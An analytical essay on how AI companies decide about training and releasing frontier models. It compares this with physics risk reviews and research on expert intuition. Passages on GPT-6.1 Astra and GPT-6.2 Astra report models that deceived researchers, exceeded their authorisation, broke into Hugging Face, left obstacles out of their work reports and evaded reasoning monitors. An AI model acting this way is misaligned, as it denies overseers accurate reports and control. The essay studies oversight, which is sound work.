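# Expert Judgement and Transparent Procedure in High-Stakes Decisions About AI

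## Deciding by judgement and deciding by procedure

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and at several points in each system's life someone has to decide what happens to it next. The company can train it further or stop. It can let its own staff use the system, for instance to write code, before anyone outside has access. It can release the system to everybody, offer it only to selected customers, or hold it back. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after trouble in internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gangwar relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). A company that sells access over the internet can monitor what customers do and switch the model off, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy the model and the company cannot take it back.

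How far should such decisions rest on the judgement of trusted people, and how far on reasoning that others can read and check? A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can help a novice develop a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or a law demands stronger safeguards. Such thresholds were still new when Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, counted four companies that had published policies built around them and sixteen that had promised to.

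The decisions are hard partly because the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, so nobody has a record of how often they occur. Buhl and colleagues treat a harm as catastrophic if it is on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a sketch of how a developer might argue that a model is safe enough, they set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. No test measures a probability like that. A developer has evaluation results from particular prompts in a particular month, and somebody may later find a way to make the same model do more. Some possible harms cannot be undone, and there is little time to decide. According to Gangwar, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with two more models within weeks, and had another planned for October.

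### From a bare verdict to a mechanical rule

Expert judgement here means a conclusion based on what a knowledgeable person thinks, even if that person cannot fully state the reasons. A procedure is transparent when the people who run it set out its steps, evidence and reasons so that others can check them. Most real decisions fall between the two.

Suppose a company asks its most experienced safety researcher whether a new model is fit for release. If she only answers yes, her colleagues have nothing to weigh but her track record. If she also explains which tests she relied on, and which alarming result she discounted and why, a colleague can dispute one step of her reasoning while accepting the rest. She might also give her reasons to people who had no part in building the model and whose job is to look for flaws. A safety case, which is a structured written argument that a system is safe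 enough for a stated use, works this way. The developer writes it, and a reviewer examines it before it goes to whoever decides. Alternatively, the company may have set a rule months earlier, such as not releasing any model that completes more than a fifth of the tasks on a certain test. Anyone who can read the score can then apply the rule without consulting her.

Each move towards the rule takes away some discretion, the freedom to choose without being bound by a rule. It takes away less judgement than it seems to, because somebody had to choose the test and the figure of a fifth. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who shows that its model stayed below a company threshold still has to explain why models below that threshold are safe. They also doubt that very specific promises suit future systems, which developers understand poorly and whose safeguards keep changing. A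 bare verdict may rest on weeks of careful private work. A decision's place on the range determines how much of it other people can check, but a decision that is easy to check can still be wrong.

### Who decides, who writes, who reads

Disputes about openness often confuse three separate questions: who makes the decision, whether anyone writes down the reasons, and who may read them. A chief executive can decide alone and publish forty pages of reasons, while a committee can vote and keep no minutes. A company that writes a thorough argument can show it only to its own staff, to outside reviewers under a promise of confidentiality, or to the public. A longer document won't satisfy someone who wants the decision taken out of the company's hands, and a new committee that meets in private does little for someone who wants to check the reasoning. Companies sometimes have reasonable grounds for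 limiting who can read their reasons, since a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon could itself help someone make one.

Two episodes in physics show how much the readership matters. In both, physicists asked whether their own project could destroy the world, and the people running it decided to go ahead. They could reason from well-tested theory, an advantage AI developers lack. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance of safety for AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities than those of 2024.

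### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists in Berkeley to work through the physics of an atomic bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official account of the Los Alamos laboratory, names nine people present. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether that fusion could release enough energy to ignite the surrounding nitrogen and spread across the planet.

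Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to rule out the reaction. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another of the nine, did the calculation. He found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told the science journalist Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and he thought that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. In an earlier interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said he had disbelieved the idea even before he did the calculation: "I didn't believe it from the first minute."

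The physicists eventually had a good argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. A nuclear fire spreads through air only if the reactions heat each new region faster than that region loses energy, and hot air loses energy very fast because its radiation escapes straight through the transparent atmosphere. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which only the most energetic of the possible reactions took place, and at the highest rate that theory allowed. Hawkins and colleagues report that even at an assumed temperature of three million electron volts, roughly 35 billion degrees, the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of 60. That temperature was a hundred times what the physicists expected at the start of a hydrogen-bomb reaction, and even further above anything a fission bomb would reach. Safety was "assured by science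 and common sense", according to the official history.

Any competent nuclear physicist could have checked this, but hardly any were in a position to. The army had put the laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico, partly to keep secrets from leaking through the scientists' friends and colleagues. The Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, took place in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Eight months later, Bethe (1946) explained to the public in a magazine article why neither air nor water could catch fire. He also wrote that such dangers need to be examined in great detail before a test. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a fuller technical report that Teller and two co-authors completed in 1946 stayed classified until 1979. Teller and his co-authors granted that the burning might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and they thought further work highly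 desirable.

Secrecy did buy something. Hawkins and colleagues describe a project that counted every month of delay, once it had enough explosive material, as a loss to the war. The scientists also held out for free discussion within the laboratory, against the military habit of telling each person only what the job required, and an awkward question from one of their own got a quick and expert answer. It was the right answer too. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the nitrogen reaction, and they found it less likely than the worst case that the theorists had assumed. (For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the number.)

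The confusion over how much risk Compton thought he was taking best shows what secrecy prevented. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he had approved the test because the calculated odds of catastrophe were slightly below his limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives that limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million. Kent, a Cambridge theorist, found nothing in the technical report from which anyone could derive a probability. According to Bethe, whose view reached Kent through an intermediary, Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe also maintained that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected Buck. It is now impossible to establish what chance of ending the world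 Compton believed he was accepting, and people outside the project had no opportunity to tell him it was too high.

### Could a collider swallow the Earth?

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons and lead nuclei together in the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. Before the collider started, some people feared that it would make microscopic black holes that would grow, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. CERN's management commissioned a 2003 safety report from a panel of independent experts, and later asked a second group to review it against newer physics. The second group published its findings as *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

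Its main argument is one that a patient reader can check by hand. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and those with energies of 10<sup>17</sup> electron volts or more hit the Earth in collisions at least as energetic as the collider's. About 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> of them arrive per square centimetre per second. Multiplying that rate by the Earth's surface area, 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres, and by its age, 4.5 billion years, gives more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> such collisions so far. About 10<sup>17</sup> collisions would occur in each of the collider's two main detectors over their planned lives. The Earth has therefore survived about a hundred thousand times as many of these collisions as the planned experiments would produce.

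Ellis and colleagues themselves point out a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. They answer that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth anyway. A neutral one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and would destroy the star in much less time than such stars are known to have lasted. They also expect any tiny black hole to evaporate at once by Hawking radiation. They report that physicists broadly agree this process occurs, but that there is no direct experimental evidence for it. The published argument therefore includes an expert judgement, but here readers can identify it and see that the argument from stars does not depend on it.

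Publication let critics follow the reasoning as it changed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicists' assurances of 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken, that the 2003 report rested its case on Hawking radiation, and that a complex 2008 paper relied on several arguments. A suspicious reader will notice that the conclusion stayed the same while the arguments for it changed, and a more charitable one will notice that stronger arguments replaced weak ones. The charitable reading seems better supported, because the 2008 case depends little on any single theory, but either reader needs the old versions to make the point.

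Openness also allowed an outside reader to catch a plain error. Some years earlier, Brookhaven National Laboratory had published a safety paper on its own smaller collider. In it, Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon under cosmic rays to put upper limits on the chance of disaster, and they described limits as weak as one in ten thousand as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, the outside reader, objected that this is no comfort when the loss is the whole planet. Even their later, tighter limit of one in a hundred thousand, multiplied by some six billion people, allows for an expected 60,000 deaths. Kent stresses that these are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and Busza and colleagues thought the theoretical arguments sufficient without them. They withdrew the reassuring language.

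Withdrawing it changed nothing in practice. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper. He objected to leaving the acceptable limit on risk to the personal criteria of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult. He wanted general agreement on the limit in advance, after a debate among physicists, the public, risk specialists and experts with no stake in the experiment.

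Experts of that sort were scarce. CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research, and Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, remarks that every potential expert witness had something at stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of catastrophe. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's own theory division. The courts did not provide an outside judgement either, because CERN has legal immunity in its host countries and jurisdictional obstacles kept every lawsuit from reaching a ruling on the merits. Physicists elsewhere could test the argument for themselves, but most of the public had to assume that a physicist with nothing to lose would have spoken up if the calculations were wrong.

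## Who decides inside AI companies

CERN took its 2008 advice mostly from theorists on its own staff. AI companies also rely on their own experts, and three of the leading ones, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published how they review dangerous models. At Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two executives normally make the final decision. A good deal also depends on smaller, earlier judgements, such as whether a model is dangerous enough to need a review.

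### Two people at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. The main document in the procedure is the risk report, a published account of the risks of the company's models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Since February 2026, these reports have served much of the purpose that binding commitments served in earlier versions of the policy.

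Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company will "usually" also ask trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for training or release go ahead. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

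The report has to explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and why. Anthropic doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given risk, so the specialists can describe the risk, but the executives have to decide whether it is worth taking. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two executives disagree.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. For example, Anthropic might conclude that its next model was dangerous in absolute terms, but that holding it back would protect hardly anyone because other companies were about to release something just as dangerous. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. A competitive company could easily talk itself into this argument, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to two executives. But the extra approval is required only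 when such reasoning plays "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of those two executives, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in whether the decision goes to the board.

Other judgements determine what gets into a report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with every model. In between, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company therefore largely decides whether a model used only by staff is risky enough to write about, although any model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research counts automatically. In the next report, Anthropic must also review internal deployments that no earlier report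 covered and state whether its decisions to deploy them still seem reasonable.

Applying even a numerical threshold takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also does so if AI progress runs at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI tools. Anthropic revised this definition again in version 3.4, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Crossing it is still one of the conditions that oblige the company to bring in an outside reviewer.

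### An advisory group without a veto

OpenAI's experts have a formal body, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Its rules are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each danger, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

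The process starts with automated tests. Staff decide beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and they send the results to the advisory group. The group also considers how good the tests were, so a score above the chosen level does not decide the outcome by itself. If the scores stay low, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold. It can also conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by experts who manually try to get dangerous help from the model.

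If a model is over the threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards, and the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives no figure for how low the risk must be.

The group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. He may reject the recommendation, and he may decide without waiting for one, because OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". He or his delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A recommendation can therefore rest on the judgement of the chair alone, whom the chief executive chose and who reports it back to him.

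The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them and can review decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. Two months before the framework appeared, OpenAI (2025) said in an update for an AI summit in Paris that the committee could delay a release on its own authority until safety concerns were resolved, but the framework does not repeat this.

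OpenAI and Anthropic differ in two further ways. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the rival. No OpenAI director has to approve the change, whereas Anthropic's board and Trust would both have to approve a decision that relied heavily on such reasoning. The companies also revise their rules differently. Changes to OpenAI's framework follow the ordinary path from the advisory group to the chief executive, while Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the Trust.

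### Four weeks in the summer of 2026

OpenAI had a hard case to decide in August 2026. On the 7th it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. It later paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new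 monitoring at about 20 per cent.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No model had reached that level before, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Some of them flag actions that a ChatGPT user may then have to review. If software is calling the model directly, the task stops instead.

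Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company went from "cannot rule out" such capabilities to a public release in 27 days, so it must have concluded within that time that it had those safeguards. It may well have been right, but the framework left the company's own people to decide when the safeguards were sufficient to resume development.

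### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is vaguer about who decides. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels only after the appropriate corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The company extended this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It has internal councils that could conduct these reviews, including an AGI Safety Council led by one of its founders, Shane Legg. But unlike the other two companies' documents, the framework does not give a named officer the final say. Outsiders can see that a committee must approve a release, but it is harder to tell whose objection could stop one or who could override that objection.

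### Can a board overrule a chief executive?

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave few details. The board was a non-profit board that controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the removal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

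The board had complete formal power, but it needed employees to keep working after its decision, and they were unwilling to. The directors had given little explanation for their decision, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and a pending sale of their shares. A fuller explanation might not have saved the decision, but it would have given the board's potential allies something to defend.

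The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for the company, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff would also find it far easier to accept the reversal of one release than the loss of their chief executive. Still, the outcome may discourage directors from overruling a determined chief executive.

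### The model that missed the bar

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-known case of a company deciding against a release. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar adds that it failed to follow instructions in internal tests and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. These faults were especially serious because the model's main improvement was supposed to be its ability to work without human help.

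OpenAI gave up a product launch, which speaks well of the people who made the decision, but it is harder to establish what standard they used to judge the model. The Preparedness Framework addresses deception only under safeguards, not as one of its three dangers. One possible argument there that a highly capable model is safe is that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. Another is that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones, and OpenAI lists lying to a user to appease them as evidence against that. The framework puts no number on "sufficiently minimal", so if this was the standard, somebody had to judge what it meant as well as whether the model met it. If OpenAI used some other standard, outsiders could not find it in the framework.

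Scientists outside OpenAI approved of its decision to halt the rollout and asked how the company had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop. But he wanted a way to find out how they made such decisions, and independent oversight so that the decisions did not depend on a voluntary process alone. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within scope and authorisation. His own reading was that being asked to achieve a goal does not give a system permission to do anything that might help.

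Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. His own research suggests that tests of a single AI agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave, so even a full set of scores might not have shown how likely harm was. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and doubted that companies' talk of slowing down changed much.

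None of these scientists opposed the decision, but there was still reason to demand an explanation, because OpenAI would soon have to decide about the next model. Somebody who doesn't know how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short cannot tell whether its successor met the same standard or a lower one. Barez raised the related worry that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause.

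OpenAI's standing disclosure policy does not cover a case like this, because the company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning for "major deployments", and a model it never releases is not a deployment. Its *Deployment safety* page, which covers how deployed models perform, lists an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra among its updates but nothing on GPT-6.1 Astra. As a result, the public learns most about the models that passed, although a detailed account of one that failed would better show the standard for release.

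On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them.

### What OpenAI published about the next one

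On 17 November, fifty days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and left less unexplained. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's use inside the company, the tests for each tracked danger, and the safeguards. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level for cyberattacks and at the High level for biological and chemical weapons. It was the first model the company had released at the High level for self-improvement.

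*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the card, reproduces OpenAI's list of highlights, some of which are unflattering. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, two models released together, scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the self-improvement rating and for reporting plainly that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. He still thought that similar scores on the behaviour tests meant lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading, and the challenge to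 grow, as models improve.

In those highlights, OpenAI compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld. Leaving obstacles out of a report seems related to, but milder than, the deception that contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI found more of this behaviour in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6 and judged it tolerable. That judgement could be right if GPT-6.1 was far worse, but readers can't check this from the highlights.

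Outside testers had some influence on GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the change strengthened a second line of defence. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

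OpenAI can publish a lot without revealing whether its Safety Advisory Group recommended a release or whether the chief executive followed the group's advice. The company promises to record the group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. It promises the public only the company's reasoning for the deployment.

### Doubts among the staff

Everything that reaches the advisory group comes from staff who run the tests and write the reports. In August 2026 a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which was updated with the company's response the day after it appeared. Both accounts could be partly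 true if a reorganisation moved people and duties elsewhere but left a team with the old name. Outsiders can't settle the question from the framework, because its section on decision-making assigns duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee but doesn't mention a preparedness team. OpenAI could have kept or dissolved the team without breaking those rules.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that some staff at AI companies fear executives will put profit first. Anthropic and OpenAI both have channels for specific complaints. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these complaints. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted risk reports, so a fair number of people could notice if the public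 version were misleading. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it.

These channels work best for reporting a skipped step or a false statement. They are less useful to someone who thinks the chief executive followed every step but gave too much weight to the benefits of a launch, because both companies' rules leave that judgement to him.

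## When an expert's intuition can be relied on

An employee who thinks a launch is a mistake may be right even if she cannot say exactly why, and the same is true of the chief executive who overrules her. People with long experience often know things they cannot put into words, so a company that accepts only written reasons will lose some of that knowledge. But many experienced people are confident and wrong. Psychologists have spent seventy years studying when expert intuition is reliable, and their answer depends less on the person than on what the person is judging.

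### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a face, which most of us can pick out of a crowd without being able to say how. In the 1980s, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that people become experts by ceasing to rely on rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car, and drives worse if he has to go back to the rule. If they were right, a company that makes its best safety researcher justify every step could get worse decisions from her.

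The sociologist Harry Collins found tacit knowledge even in physics. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found none that had managed it from written accounts alone. The laboratories that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. Collins later pointed out that much of this kind of knowledge is unwritten simply because its owner wants to keep it secret or doesn't realise that others lack it. A company can get that part written down if it asks.

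In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting companies, who had no time to explain their decisions as they made them. The researchers found that a commander in a hurry usually considered only one option, though they had expected him to compare two. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the commander recognises the fire as similar to others he has met in more than a decade of experience, and this brings a plausible plan to mind. He imagines carrying it out, and if it would work, he acts on it. If it has a fault, he tries to fix it, and he moves on to the next most plausible plan only if the fix is too difficult.

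Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns had a similar skill. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme. A doctor who waited for the nurses to explain their judgement before acting on it would have treated some babies too late, but other hospitals could use the knowledge only after someone had put it into words.

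### Regularity and practice

Klein had spent his career studying successes like these, while Daniel Kahneman made his name studying errors of judgement, starting with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt sure he could tell how well the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Decades later, he and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed about experts, and found that they mostly agreed.

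Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings up an answer stored in memory. The answer can be relied on only if the environment is regular enough that cues a person could notice reliably go with what happens next. The person must also have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Public information about a company hardly ever gives a usable sign of where its share price will go, because the price would already reflect it, so a trader can practise for thirty years without learning to predict the price. An environment can be regular even when luck affects the results. A good poker player loses many hands but reliably makes better bets. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but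 only under conditions that can be specified.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

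An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is good. People feel confident when the pieces of evidence fit together, which can happen because the pieces are redundant. A release committee that sees five reassuring test scores will feel surer than one that sees a single score, even if all five tests use similar prompts and would miss the same problem. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn it.

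### Clinicians against formulas

Kahneman's doubts about experts owed much to a 1954 book by the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success at college or violent behaviour. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no difference. The formulas had some of their largest leads in predicting college grades, suicide attempts and throat infections.

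An experiment that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970 helps to explain why. He had personality test results for 861 patients, each with a separately established diagnosis, and asked 29 clinicians to judge from the results whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic. The test gave eleven scores, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>11</sub>. For each clinician Goldberg worked out the weights that came closest to reproducing his or her judgements:

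judgement ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>11</sub>*x*<sub>11</sub>

He then applied those weights to new patients and compared the results with the same clinician's judgements. The imitation was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It contained only the clinician's own knowledge but, unlike a person, it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

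This evidence doesn't show that a company could hand its release decisions to a formula. A formula needs a measurable outcome, many similar past cases, and conditions that stay much the same. Goldberg had 861 patients with known diagnoses, but nobody has a record of hundreds of frontier models, some of which caused a catastrophe. Experts also did much of the work behind the formulas by choosing which variables to include. Meehl himself noted that a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

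The comparisons of experts with formulas mostly come from noisy tasks in which every available cue is weak. Kahneman and Klein found no case in which a formula used a strong cue that clinicians had overlooked, and they think people generally find strong cues with enough practice and quick feedback. So the evidence counts heavily against an expert who weighs many weak cues in her head, but much less against one who spots a single glaring fault.

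### Tetlock's political experts

Political forecasting turned out to be even harder. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over many years and waited to see what happened. At long range, these highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Kahneman and Klein attribute the poor results mostly to the task, because they think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

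Tetlock later had much better results with superforecasters, people with no special training in the subject who had shown unusual accuracy on short-range questions about world events. They were also well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) credits the improvement to structured methods and regular calibration. The shorter range must have helped too, since forecasters who learn the answer within months can correct their habits.

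### Spotting a flawed evaluation

Suppose an experienced tester looks at a model's score and says it can't be right. The regularities she needs probably exist, because a faulty evaluation often leaves traces, such as a wrong answer that the scoring program accepted or a run that a time limit cut off halfway. She also gets practice, because she sees many test runs and can often confirm or reject her suspicion within hours by reading what the model did.

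Outsiders can sometimes spot weak evidence too. In late 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems, a level that the median expert on a large panel had just predicted for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presented this as a sign that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were only two more than their combined total. Anyone could check this count, and the reader was right that the score alone was weak evidence for the institute's view of progress, although later results supported that view.

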